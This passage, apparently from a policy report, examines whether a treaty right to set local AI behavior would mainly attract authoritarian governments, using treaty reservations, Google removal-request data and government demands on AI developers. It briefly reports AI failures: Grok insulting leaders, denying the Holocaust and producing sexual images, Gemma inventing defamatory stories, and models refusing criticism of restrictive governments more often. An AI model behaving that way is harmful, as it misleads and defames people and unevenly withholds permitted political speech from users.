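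However, the number of reservations is a poor measure of how much of a treaty they exclude. Saudi Arabia joined the convention on discrimination against women in 2000 and declared that it was not bound wherever the convention conflicted with Islamic law. That one reservation could exempt Saudi Arabia from more of the convention than a long list of technical reservations would exempt a European democracy from.

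A dictatorship may also enter few reservations because, if its judges never rule against it, it can accept every article and ignore the ones it dislikes. In *Avoiding Obligation*, Hill measured how well each country's own law protects civil, political and personal integrity rights, and compared this with what the treaties require. Governments were more likely to enter reservations when domestic standards were laxer than the treaty's and when their courts were likely to enforce it. Hill concludes that particular legal institutions explain the adoption of these treaties better than a broad division between democracies and autocracies.

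Governments also differ in the kind of reservation they make. McKibben and Western's *'Reserved Ratification'* (2018) tracks reservations to human rights treaties registered with the United Nations over time. It argues that governments anticipate the domestic challenges a treaty could cause and choose reservations to prevent them, and that their choice depends on their existing policies and their relations with the legislature and the courts. China, for instance, made no reservation to the torture convention's ban on torture, but rejected its committee's power to investigate systematic torture and the referral of disputes to the International Court of Justice. This resembles the pattern in Vreeland's data and suggests that organizers of an AI treaty should worry more about requests for exemption from inspection than about requests for local rules as such.

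### Where the comparison with reservations fails

A reservation reduces a state's own obligations. Saudi Arabia's reservations to the women's convention, for example, don't require foreign companies to change anything. A right to set local AI behavior would give the state power over foreign developers and over their models' output to local users.

Both a treaty reservation and a right to set local AI behavior can leave users worse off. A reservation may deny citizens a protection that the treaty would otherwise have given them, as has happened to women in Saudi Arabia. But a government that enters a reservation must still carry out its policies with its own police, courts and money. If governments could set local AI behavior, a foreign developer would do much of that work, so they would have reason to ask for more rules than they would bother to enforce themselves.

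This difference also limits what Neumayer's result can show. According to Hill, reservations are most useful to governments that have independent courts. Power over a foreign provider is useful with or without such courts, and a government may find it more useful if no court can stop it from abusing that power. So an authoritarian government that never made reservations could still badly want this right. The research on reservations does establish that it is normal for democracies to insist on national exceptions, so doing so is weak evidence that a government intends to repress.

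Reservations are also easier to undo. *Social Pressure in the International Human Rights Regime* finds that pressure from other states and international institutions often leads governments to withdraw them. A government that had spent years shaping what AI tells its citizens would probably be less willing to give up that control.

### Culture in Paris, telecommunications in Dubai

Two negotiations come closer to the right, because both concerned a state's power over what reaches its population from abroad.

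In October 2005 UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, adopted a convention on the diversity of cultural expressions. France and Canada led the campaign for it. France required radio stations to play a minimum share of songs in French, and Canada had lost a trade dispute in 1997 over protecting its magazines from American ones. Both wanted a treaty that recognized such policies as legitimate, so they could defend them against trade negotiators' objections. The convention affirms each state's sovereign right to protect and promote cultural expression on its territory, including through quotas, subsidies and public broadcasting. It also forbids anyone to invoke it to justify infringing human rights.

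The vote was 148 to 2, with the United States and Israel opposed and four countries abstaining. American officials warned that governments could use the text to restrict trade and the free flow of information. More than 150 parties have since joined, including the European Union and nearly all its members, as well as China, Cuba and Belarus. A right to regulate foreign content therefore appealed to both democratic and authoritarian governments, and democracies were its main promoters.

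The precedent is weaker than that vote makes it look. Members gave up almost nothing in return, so their support doesn't show that any of them would have made concessions to get the right. The convention also doesn't require foreign studios or broadcasters to adapt their work. States could already impose quotas, and the convention mainly gave them a better legal argument for doing so.

The Dubai conference of December 2012 went very differently. The International Telecommunication Union, another UN agency, had called it to revise a 1988 treaty on international telephone and telegraph traffic. Russia, China, Saudi Arabia and a few others proposed recognizing a government's right to regulate the internet within its borders, but withdrew the proposal during the conference. The final text stated that it did not cover the content of communications, but it included articles on network security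 and unsolicited bulk messages. The conference also adopted a non-binding resolution on the internet. The United States and its allies feared that governments would cite the article on bulk messages to justify filtering speech.

On the last day, 89 of the 144 states entitled to sign did so. Based on a rough match with Freedom House's ratings for that year, about a third of the signatories were "Not Free", about 40% were "Partly Free" and a quarter were "Free". Authoritarian governments were therefore a minority of the signatories, though all but a few of the "Not Free" governments signed, compared with only about a third of the "Free" ones. The states that refused included the United States, Canada, Japan, India and almost every European democracy.

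The Dubai treaty is the best historical support for the objection that a right to set local AI behavior would mainly attract authoritarian governments, though other motives could have produced much the same split between signers and non-signers. Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and South Korea all signed, as did many poorer countries with no particular interest in filtering. The treaty also dealt with roaming charges and with connections for landlocked states. A late addition to the preamble recognized states' right of access to international telecommunication services, which appealed to governments under foreign sanctions. Close allies of the United States may have followed its lead in not signing.

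The refusals also give reason to doubt the four-state example's assumption that an autocracy's decision to join doesn't affect the democracies' decisions. In Dubai, many democracies rejected a fairly mild text partly because of which governments had pushed for more and what those governments might do with it. They included Canada and France, which had campaigned for national control over culture seven years earlier. If the same governments suspected that a right to set local AI behavior was meant for censors, a treaty that offered it could lose democratic members as well as fail to attract new ones.

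## Do authoritarian governments ask for more content removal than democracies?

Governments' requests to technology companies show more directly than treaty votes what they want people not to see. The longest record of these requests is Google's. Courts, police forces, regulators and other public bodies ask the company to take down videos, search results and blog posts. Google's *Government requests to remove content* counts 489,007 requests from 2011 to June 2024, naming 5.6 million items. These requests resemble a right to set local AI behavior because in both cases a government wants a foreign company to change what local users see. Governments have also made demands of AI developers, but only for a few years.

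### The 2020 correlation

A study published in 2024 compared Google's 2020 figures on removal requests with Freedom House's scores for the same year, which run from 0 (least free) to 100. It covered 40,370 requests from 86 countries about the three products that attract the most requests: YouTube, web search and the blogging service Blogger. The study used 1,006 entries from Google's data, each giving one country's requests about one product for one reason, rather than country totals.

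Less free countries tended to make more requests, but the correlation between freedom score and number of requests was only -0.136, where -1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship. Freedom score therefore accounts for less than 2% of the variation in requests between entries. The result is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the test treats entries from the same country as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

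The study then repeated the test for three of the reasons given:

| Reason for the request | Entries | Correlation with freedom score | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government criticism | 23 | -0.519 | Yes |
| National security | 60 | -0.254 | Yes, narrowly |
| Defamation | 179 | -0.142 | No (p = 0.058) |

The relationship is strongest for government criticism, where the selection effect critics fear would matter most. But with only 23 entries, one or two countries with large numbers could produce a correlation of that size.

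The study's abstract wrongly says that freer countries asked for more removals on grounds of defamation. The reported correlation is negative, which would mean that less free countries asked for more. That correlation isn't statistically significant either, so the test supports neither claim.

### How much of this is Russia?

Russia made 29,712 of the 40,370 requests, and a single Russian entry accounted for 9,526 of them.

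| Country | Freedom House rating for 2020 | Requests | Share of all requests | Share without Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Not Free | 29,712 | 74% | – |
| South Korea | Free | 1,827 | 5% | 17% |
| India | Partly Free | 1,636 | 4% | 15% |
| Turkey | Not Free | 1,291 | 3% | 12% |
| United States | Free | 436 | 1% | 4% |
| China | Not Free | 172 | under 1% | 2% |
| 80 others | mixed | 5,296 | 13% | 50% |

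Excluding Russia, the three countries that asked for content removal most often each fell into a different Freedom House category. On V-Dem's scale, India counts as authoritarian too.

The study does not report the correlation without Russia, but its published averages allow a rough check. Russia's freedom score for 2020 was 20. The overall correlation implies that the average request from outside Russia came from a country that scored about 66, close to India's 67. The average entry from outside Russia scored around 70. Most of the relationship therefore disappears without Russia, since the remaining requests came from countries only slightly less free than if requests had been spread evenly across entries.

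Russia has continued to make the most removal requests. Surfshark's *Content removal attempts from Google this decade* (2025), an analysis by a company that sells privacy software, counts nearly 330,000 requests between January 2020 and June 2024, of which Russia made 64%, South Korea 10% and India 5%. Freedom House rated eight of the 15 countries that made the most requests "Free", four "Partly Free", and only Russia, Turkey and Vietnam "Not Free".

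Figures for the blogging site Tumblr look similar. Its owner, Automattic, reports 171 government demands about the site in the first half of 2025, 97 of them from Russia. "Free" countries made 51 of the other 74, including 24 from South Korea. Turkey, the only other "Not Free" country on the list, made four.

These counts are not adjusted for population. In 2020, South Korea made about one request to Google for every 28,000 inhabitants, Turkey one for every 65,000, and India fewer than one for every 850,000. Russia made one for every 5,000, so it is still far ahead per person.

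### Governments that do not need to ask

China's 172 requests are a poor measure of how much it censors, because it has blocked Google's main services for years and few people there can see the material it would want removed. Its requests to Google stopped after 2020. Qatar made one request in 2020 and Iraq two, although they scored only 25 and 17 for freedom. The 2024 study suggests that some governments with low scores rarely request removals because they already stop unwelcome material from appearing and people censor themselves.

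Google's record therefore undercounts authoritarian demand, probably by a lot. A government appears in it only if its citizens can use Google, somebody publishes what the government dislikes, and officials think asking will work. Russia met all three conditions for most of the period. It wanted to control what people saw but had left YouTube and Google's search engine open, so it may be a better guide than China to what an authoritarian government would ask of a foreign AI service it chose to allow in.

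The number of requests also varies among democracies, because a country whose courts regularly rule on online speech will generate more than one that leaves such disputes to private settlement. Surfshark's *Governments’ content removal requests to Google* (2023) finds that 104 of 150 countries made fewer than 100 requests in ten years, so most governments of either kind rarely ask Google to remove anything.

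### What has changed since 2020

Requests rose almost every year from 2011 and peaked at 60,159 in the first half of 2023. They fell to 40,239 in the first half of 2024, though they covered a record 604,741 items. Voronoi (2026), a site that publishes data graphics, reports about 25,000 items for the first half of 2025, but that number is far too low for items and fits the series for requests.

Much of the rise and fall comes from requests citing national security, which went from 4,205 in the second half of 2021 to 23,410 in the second half of 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia made 96% of all such requests between 2020 and mid-2024, according to Surfshark. By the first half of 2025, the most common reason worldwide was privacy and security, with 4,958 requests, so national security requests must have fallen to less than half their level a year earlier. Russia began slowing down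 YouTube in 2024, and it may have had less reason to request the removal of individual videos once fewer Russians could watch them.

Google's newest figures cover January to June 2026. Russia made the most removal requests, followed by South Korea and India, according to *Content removal requests from Indian agencies, courts to Google jump 61 pc* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency IANS. India made 4,006 requests, 61% more than in the previous six months. The same three countries led in 2020, in the same order.

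### Defamation and government criticism

The reasons for removal requests differ more between regimes than the totals do. Google's *What is a content removal request?* defines defamation requests as those about harm to reputation, including libel, slander and damage to companies. Its government criticism category covers complaints about criticism of government policy or of politicians in their official capacity.

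In *Three Things Worth Noticing in the Google Removal Request Data*, Maynard, who was a main writer of the Greater China part of Google's report for a decade, discusses requests from 2019 to mid-2025. France, Germany, India and Brazil dominate the defamation requests, which Maynard attributes to active courts applying national laws that restrict more speech than American law does. A smaller group of countries, with different records on press freedom, makes a disproportionate share of the requests about government criticism. Maynard concludes that the reasons for a country's requests are much more informative than the total number.

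Outside Russia, the leading reasons for removal requests since 2020 have been privacy and security, defamation, and fraud. South Korea made 70% of the privacy and security requests, a category that includes identity theft and intimate images published without consent. The cases Google describes are often mundane. French courts ordered it to remove 115 web addresses from search results because the sites infringed broadcasting rights to sports matches. Australia's online safety regulator had it remove nine that showed crime, cruelty and violence. In the terms used earlier for AI, these cases concern ordinary law and public-interest rules.

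Russia's requests are much more political. In 2022 it cited national security in 61% of its requests. It objected to YouTube videos about military mobilization and to Wikipedia articles about Xi Jinping, China's leader. It also asked Google to take down a website documenting civilian casualties in Ukraine. Google refused, partly because the legal grounds were not clearly linked to the site's content, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Reveals Surge in Questionable Removal Requests From Russian Government*. But some of Russia's requests are not political on their face. Over the decade to 2022, 29% cited copyright and 13% concerned regulated goods and services, such as drugs and gambling.

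### How far the labels can be trusted

Democracies and authoritarian governments both cite defamation when they ask for content to be removed. Turkey, which Freedom House has rated "Not Free" since its 2018 report, made more than a fifth of all defamation requests in the decade to 2022, ahead of the United States, Brazil, India and Germany. Some defamation requests may also be aimed at government criticism, since a politician who wants to silence a critic can sue for defamation. Google notes that governments use defamation, privacy and even copyright law against political speech.

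Defamation requests do not always come from judges, either. In India, 2,130 requests in the first half of 2026 were for defamation, but courts made only 695 requests on all subjects, so at least two thirds of the defamation requests came from somebody else. That was most likely the police, who made 2,870 requests in total. Google generally relies on courts to decide whether a statement is defamatory, and for good reason, since no one independent has tested a police officer's opinion that a video defames a minister.

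The label "national security" is just as unclear. TechRadar's *these countries had the most takedown requests this decade* reports that it was the most common reason for requests in Britain, France, Russia and Kazakhstan. It can cover requests to remove a terrorist group's recruitment video as well as requests to remove a list of war dead.

Even the category of government criticism can be disputed, because Google's staff assign the categories. Bangladesh made 279 requests in the first half of 2025, and Google classified 181 of them as government criticism. According to The Daily Star's *Bangladesh made 279 requests for content removal in first half of 2025* (2025), the interim government replied that Google has no category for misinformation or propaganda, so complaints about these were counted as government criticism. The government had an obvious interest in saying so, but Google does lack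 such a category. Freedom House rates Bangladesh "Partly Free", so a count of requests from authoritarian governments would leave these out.

### What regime type predicts

Regime type predicts the subject of requests better than their number. In Google's record, a government's freedom score only weakly predicts how much removal it requests, and most of that relationship depends on one country. A fuller record would probably show a stronger link, because the missing demand comes largely from governments that block or intimidate instead of asking. The evidence on subject is also limited in places, since it consists of a correlation from 23 entries, Maynard's reading of the later data and the content of Russia's requests. But all three support the same conclusion, and the main sources of error in the labels, such as Turkish defamation cases, tend to put political censorship in milder categories.

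This partly supports the selection objection. Authoritarian governments would probably value control over political speech more than democracies would. But there is no sign that they are keener than democracies to have a say over privacy, fraud, defamation and the protection of children, and democracies already use their existing powers in these areas.

The number of requests does not measure how much a government would give up to have them obeyed. Asking Google to remove a video takes an official a few minutes, while the treaty would require a capable state to forgo frontier AI. South Korea's many privacy requests show that it wants foreign companies to follow its rules, but it could want that very much and still refuse to give up frontier AI for it.

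## What have governments sought from AI models so far?

Google's record shows what governments want removed after publication. A government can also ask an AI developer to shape a model's answers in advance, but few are known to have asked this of a foreign developer. The two clearest cases involve ChatGPT and come from countries at opposite ends of Freedom House's scale.

### Estonia's tutor

In 2025 Estonia launched AI Leap, a national program for AI in schools. Its main product, an app for upper secondary students, runs on ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for schools and universities. According to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, a team that included the education ministry and university researchers tailored the app, which has reached nearly all of the country's 154 upper secondary schools.

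The main change is in how the model teaches. If a student asks ordinary ChatGPT for an essay about Greek gods, it writes one. Apolitical's *AI Leap* explains that the Estonian app behaves very differently because it is meant to guide students instead of giving them answers. Euronews (2026) lists persistence, critical thinking and the habit of questioning AI output among its aims. Google made a similar "Socratic" version of Gemini for Estonia, according to ARY News' *Estonia gives high school students free ChatGPT access in pilot program*.

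Both sides have publicly confirmed all of this. In May, OpenAI (2026) reported more than 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers as users, and said it was working with the University of Tartu and Stanford to study the effect on learning.

Estonia, a democracy, put real effort into changing how a foreign model behaved, and it also bargained over data. The Innovator's *Focus On AI* reports that OpenAI and Google had to sign agreements not to train their models on student data and to store it only in agreed data centers. The ministry negotiated with the French developer Mistral too but found that its product wasn't ready, though the ministry is still willing to add a European supplier.

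Nothing in the published terms concerns political speech. But a national curriculum includes national history, and Estonia's curriculum treats the Soviet takeover of 1940 as an occupation, which the Russian government disputes. So even a tutor built for teaching takes a side on some political questions.

### The Emirati version

In February 2026 the news site Semafor reported that OpenAI was working on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) with G42, an AI conglomerate in Abu Dhabi. G42's chairman is the president's brother and the country's national security adviser. The report, Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, contains claims of very different strength:

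- OpenAI officials confirmed that the company was fine-tuning a version for the Emirati government's own use.
- Unnamed people familiar with the project said that this version would accommodate the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions.
- One unnamed person who had worked on it said that the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

The last claim is a hope, and the report doesn't say that OpenAI agreed to it. The two sides were still working out the details. OpenAI also planned to keep offering the global version of ChatGPT in the UAE. It would restrict only content that Emirati law prohibits, and it would notify users when it did so.

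The partnership has since grown considerably, mostly in other areas. On November 2, 2026, OpenAI signed four agreements with organizations in Abu Dhabi. One covers a project to turn government regulations into a form that AI systems can read, according to the state news agency's account in Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026). The systems then help officials check permit applications, starting with food imports, and officials make the final decisions. Two other agreements cover the national oil company and a sovereign investment fund. The fourth is a five-year agreement with Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, to bring OpenAI's models into government, businesses and schools. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Inception42 will also build products together for large Emirati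 organizations.

The state agency's account doesn't mention a localized ChatGPT or political content, and the version Semafor described doesn't seem to have launched publicly. This is weak evidence either way, because a state news agency would be unlikely to advertise a political slant, and the five-year agreement is broad enough to include a localized model. An Abu Dhabi official says in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026) that the partnership began early in the year, which fits the timing of Semafor's report but doesn't confirm its contents. Ten months after that report, the claim that matters most to the selection objection still comes from only one unnamed person.

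### What OpenAI lets a government change

On the same day as Semafor's report, OpenAI published its terms for localization, which it presents as part of its model specification. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products, localization may change the language or tone of an answer but not the substance or balance of its facts. ChatGPT must also tell users about omissions required by law and about anything that localization adds. A further set of "red lines" covers every deployment, including those for governments, and bars the use of OpenAI's models for persecution, mass surveillance, manipulation or eroding participation in civic life.

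Suppose a user in Dubai asks about political parties, which are illegal in the UAE, and Emirati law forbids part of the answer. Under OpenAI's terms, ChatGPT could reply in Gulf Arabic, leave out the forbidden part and say that it had done so. It could not claim that Emiratis have no interest in parties. A government can therefore have information withheld if users are told about the omission, but it cannot have propaganda added.

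These terms may leave some room for a model that gives officials a political line without telling them. The promises about facts and notices apply where OpenAI serves consumers directly, while the Emirati version is for the government. OpenAI also says that its model specification applies wherever its models run, so the rule on objectivity may well cover a government version too. If it doesn't, only the red lines would clearly apply, and it is hard to say whether a slanted briefing for a civil servant counts as "manipulation".

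OpenAI also set these terms itself and can rewrite them. Other leading developers don't appear to have published an equivalent policy on what a government may change for its population, though each has related rules. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy forbids customers to use its model, Claude, to identify content for a government to censor. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, makes even-handed answers on political topics the default, but lets businesses that deploy the model change this within limits. Google aims for Gemini to give a range of views on contested political questions unless the user asks for a particular one. After the "white genocide" episode in May 2025, xAI began publishing Grok's standing instructions, which lets outsiders see changes but doesn't limit what instructions the company may give.

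### Who has joined OpenAI for Countries

In May 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a program for governments that offered customized versions of ChatGPT to countries that would prefer to build on "democratic AI rails" (OpenAI, 2025). The first partner was the UAE, which Freedom House rates "Not Free". OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* nonetheless described the program as "rooted in democratic values". The partnership was mainly about a very large data center.

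Most later partners are democracies. The program's education branch and the recent deals with Malta and Chile cover eleven countries. Freedom House rates seven of them "Free": Chile, Estonia, Greece, Italy, Malta, Slovakia, and Trinidad and Tobago. Singapore is "Partly Free", Kazakhstan and the UAE are "Not Free", and Jordan's score is close to the line between "Partly Free" and "Not Free". Counting infrastructure partners such as Norway would add to the democratic majority.

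But most of these countries joined for reasons other than controlling a model's answers. Chile's non-binding agreement, from November 2026, covers training for civil servants and help for startups (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*). Malta wanted a free year of ChatGPT Plus for citizens who complete a course on AI. Kazakhstan is using ChatGPT Edu in all 20 of its regions and has put 84,000 educators through training. Slovakia's education ministry used OpenAI's agents to draft professional standards for teachers. Of the eleven countries, only Estonia and the UAE seem to have made a publicly known request to change how the model responds.

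OpenAI, by contrast, says that governments consistently ask for AI they can build with the company, not just a translated product, and that it is exploring localization pilots with unnamed countries. OpenAI sells this service, so it has a reason to describe demand as widespread.

Other arrangements also mostly involve education and testing. South Korea's AI safety institute agreed in June 2026 to work with OpenAI on safety assessments that reflect the Korean language and social context, according to Prokerala's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic gave teachers in Iceland access to Claude. In December 2025 El Salvador, which is "Partly Free", chose Grok as a tutor for more than 5,000 public schools, with lessons fitted to the national curriculum. This was seven months after the "white genocide" episode, so the government evidently didn't consider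 an unstable model disqualifying.

### Rules that protect the government

Governments negotiate for some of what they want through partnerships and impose other demands by law. Authoritarian governments' legal demands are much more political than the ones they negotiate.

China has the most developed rules. Since August 2023, it has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that could subvert state power or damage national unity. Freedom House's *Advances In AI are Compounding Internet Freedom’s Decline* (2023) reports that Chinese services are also barred from incorporating ChatGPT.

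A 2024 technical standard describes how Chinese developers should test their models for compliance. A model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a second sample, which includes questions about China's political system, history and culture. A developer can't comply by making the model avoid politics altogether, because the model has to discuss the political system acceptably. OpenAI's terms would allow the refusals if ChatGPT disclosed them, but not the slanted answers. A treaty right that followed those terms would give a government like China's only part of what it demands at home.

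Vietnam's approach is similar. Both countries require foreign and domestic chatbots to follow the Communist Party line on sensitive topics, according to Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*, an essay whose authors also worked on Freedom House's annual internet report. The essay also describes a joint Russian and Belarusian plan from June 2025 to develop AI built on "fundamental and traditional values", a phrase both governments also use to justify restricting access to the global internet. The plan is a statement of intent and doesn't yet show what a Russian model would have to say about, for example, the war in Ukraine.

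In July 2025, Turkish prosecutors opened an investigation and a court in Ankara blocked access to some of Grok's output after Grok's replies to Turkish users insulted President Erdoğan, the republic's founder Atatürk and religious values. The insults followed a change at xAI that made Grok more abusive.

Grok also abused Polish politicians in the same week, including the prime minister, Donald Tusk. Poland's digital affairs minister said the country would report xAI to the European Commission, and argued that freedom of speech belongs to people, not machines. Turkey and Poland both objected to a model insulting their leaders, but Turkey used criminal law and blocking, while Poland turned to a regulator that its own government doesn't control.

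### What democracies have demanded

Democratic governments' demands cover more subjects, most often children. In September 2025 Australia's online safety regulator said that its age-check rules for under-16s would apply to some AI companies, particularly those offering "companions" that simulate friendship or romance. Britain extended a law on sexual images made without consent to cover AI tools, and opened an investigation into Grok after X, the social network where Grok operates, failed to remove such images, some of children. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), the main essay of Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2026*, describes both cases. Indonesia and Malaysia, which Freedom House rates "Partly Free", went further in January 2026 and temporarily blocked Grok over sexual images.

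The first serious conflict was over privacy, and one regulator in a middle-sized market got OpenAI to change ChatGPT by threatening its access to that market. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy. It reopened the service about a month later with clearer privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and an age check.

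Some demands from democratic governments do concern political speech. In November 2025 Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for disinfection against typhus. Holocaust denial is a crime in France, and prosecutors in Paris added the posts to an existing investigation of X.

Before the Dutch national election in October 2025, the country's data protection authority warned that chatbots from OpenAI, xAI and Mistral were "unreliable and clearly biased" as sources of voting advice, because their recommendations leaned toward parties on the far left and far right. Mchangama, who directs the Future of Free Speech, a research center, treats this warning as part of a wider effort by democratic governments to control what AI tells people. But the authority didn't order the companies to change anything, and it objected to the chatbots misleading voters, not to their criticizing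 the government.

Mchangama's other main example looks worse for democracies. When the US senator Marsha Blackburn learned that Google's open-weight model Gemma had invented defamatory stories about her, she told a Google executive to "shut it down". Google ended consumer access to the model the next day. Blackburn had a real grievance, but no court had ruled on the stories, and a politician's complaint was enough to make a model less available to everybody.

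The US government has also set terms for what models say. An executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directs agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that developers should not build into models. Like the reported Emirati plan, the order applies only to models that the government buys. It permits ideological judgments that the user asks for or can readily see, so disclosure is a partial remedy, as it is under OpenAI's terms. Critics worry that developers who want federal contracts will apply the same rules to the models they sell to everyone else.

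### What Freedom on the Net 2026 found

*Freedom on the Net 2026* assesses 38 countries from June 2025 to May 2026. Internet freedom declined for the 16th year in a row, worsening in 16 countries and improving in eight. Estonia had the freest online environment, and China, Iran and Myanmar had the least free.

On AI, Vesteinsson finds that recent laws have mostly been narrow, aimed at specific problems such as impersonation, harassment and harm to children. Some of them still enabled censorship or threatened to:

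- India's rules of February 2026 require prominent labels on AI-generated content. They also cut the time that platforms have to remove anything the authorities flag from 36 hours to three, which leaves little time to check whether a complaint is justified. Civil society groups fear that the government will use this against journalism and satire.
- The Mexican state of San Luis Potosí banned the unauthorized use of a person's image or voice in AI-generated content, along with deliberate AI disinformation. Although the law has an exception for journalism, the authorities used it in May 2026 to arrest two online journalists. They had reported on a video in which a gang accused the governor of corruption, and the governor said that AI had generated it.

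India and Mexico are both "Partly Free", and both rules have a purpose that most democracies would share. But governments can use a widely accepted purpose, such as preventing defamation in requests to Google or protecting children, to pursue political aims. China's draft rules of June 2025 list "harmful" information that services must keep from minors, and the list largely matches what the Communist Party wants to keep from adults too. In Turkey, a bill to keep children under 15 off social media would check ages only through the government's digital identity system, which would tie every account to a real name.

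### Sorting the cases

The table sorts the cases by Freedom House rating and by the four kinds of content. It leaves out partnerships that only provide access or training.

| Kind of content | Free | Partly Free | Not Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and manners | Estonia: teaching style and curriculum; South Korea: safety tests suited to Korean | El Salvador: curriculum | UAE: local Arabic dialect |
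| Ordinary law | Italy: privacy | India: labels; Mexico (one state): impersonation | China: labels |
| Public-interest rules | Australia: AI companions and children; Britain: sexual images | Indonesia and Malaysia: sexual images | China: AI companions, minors and suicide (proposed in 2025) |
| Political speech | France: Holocaust denial; Netherlands: voting advice; Poland: insults to politicians; United States: "woke AI" in federal purchases | India: fast removal on official request; Mexico (one state): arrests of journalists | China and Vietnam: party line; Russia: "traditional values"; Turkey: insults to leaders and religion; UAE: monarchy's line (one unnamed source) |

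Every "Not Free" government in the table has an entry under political speech, compared with four of the nine "Free" ones. Chinese and Vietnamese rules protect the ruling party from criticism, whereas the French and Dutch cases concern false history and bad advice to voters. Among the "Free" countries in the table, only Poland's government objected to what a model said about its own politicians. These differences fit the pattern in Google's record and again support the premise that authoritarian governments would value control over political speech more than democratic ones would.

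Authoritarian governments have also made some of the mild demands in the table. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. Its proposed rules on AI companions would require a human to take over when a user talks about suicide, which an Australian or British regulator might also want. An authoritarian government can want a right to set AI behavior for both ordinary and political reasons, and observers could not tell from a clause that covers both which mattered more to it.

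These 19 governments are a small and skewed sample. Six of them (Britain, France, Indonesia, Malaysia, Poland and Turkey) are included because of something Grok produced, so the table partly reflects one developer's failures. Freedom House paused its coverage of 34 countries in the 2026 edition and chose the remaining 38 to represent a range of conditions, so its findings don't show worldwide proportions. The entries also differ in force, from a Chinese law that covers every public chatbot to a non-binding Dutch warning.

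The missing cases probably make authoritarian governments look less demanding than they are. Democracies tend to make their demands publicly, through laws, court orders and press statements. An authoritarian government can agree terms with a company in private, and the Emirati request became public only because people involved talked to a reporter. China and Russia would probably make the most political demands, but the main American developers had already closed their chatbots to users there, so neither government had much reason to negotiate over how those chatbots should answer.

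## Would authoritarian governments gain anything they do not already have?

China and Russia want control over what AI tells their citizens about politics, but neither needs a treaty to pursue it. A government can block foreign chatbots, license them, build its own, alter an open-weight model or make a deal with a developer. So v in the joining rule must count only what the right adds beyond the best of these options. The capable autocracy in the four-state example valued the right at 6 and needed at least 5 to join. If its best alternative already supplied 2 of those 6, v would fall to 4 and it would stay out.

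### Blocking

A government that blocks a foreign model keeps out whatever the model might say, but also loses everything the model can do. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iranian authorities kept most of the population off the internet for about 88 days, the longest nationwide shutdown that Vesteinsson reports. By May, Iranian providers were selling "Internet Pro" packages at five times the normal price to subscribers who consented to surveillance. Such a system lets people the government trusts keep some of the benefits of foreign services.

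Russia keeps a register of approved sites that should stay online during shutdowns, and a February 2026 law lets its security service cut connections when a presidential decree calls for it. Kyrgyzstan has given one state company a monopoly on international traffic, which makes filtering much easier.

Officials get around the barriers too, because the foreign models are better. At a meeting of President Putin's human rights council in December 2025, the entrepreneur Igor Ashmanov warned that Russian officials were using Western models for their daily work and would leak state secrets, according to Jamestown's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*. Albergotti also expects dissidents to pass around open-weight models small enough to run on a phone. A treaty right wouldn't help a censor much against those copies, because it would bind developers who serve users, not people who have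 a copy of the model.

### Licensing and local law

A government that admits foreign models can set conditions, and it loses only the models whose developers refuse them. Russia's first AI law, which took effect in September 2026, covers models with at least a billion parameters. *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) notes that the law may apply to foreign developers who serve Russian users. State support goes to Russian companies whose models conform to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Under the proposed procedure, accredited laboratories would question each model and try to get around its safeguards.

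Russia stopped short of a general ban on foreign models. *В России отказались от запрета зарубежных нейросетей* (Кодачигов, 2026), a report in Izvestia, says the June version of the bill let sensitive sectors keep using their existing foreign systems until 2032, provided the data stayed in Russia. The government presumably concluded that its own industry could not yet replace them.

Local law works only on a developer that wants access to the local market. Italy could make OpenAI change ChatGPT by threatening the company's access to Italian users. A poor country with few paying customers has much less leverage, and a developer that dislikes its rules can leave.

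Commercial AI models already withhold some criticism of restrictive governments where no law requires it. The Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta funds to review its content decisions, asked ten models for protest flyers, limericks and other criticism of various governments. It sent the requests from Australia, where none of those governments' speech laws apply. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* reports that models from American companies, as well as DeepSeek, were less willing to criticize governments that restrict speech. The models refused 34% of requests about restrictive countries and 14% of those about permissive ones, according to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*. Claude, for example, wrote a pamphlet against Donald Trump but not one against Saudi Arabia's crown prince.

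The board couldn't establish why, but training data may be part of the reason. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a separate study in which ChatGPT said in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but in Chinese that it depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence the models. Censors therefore get some help without any effort, though the models still complied with about two thirds of the requests about restrictive countries.

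### Domestic models

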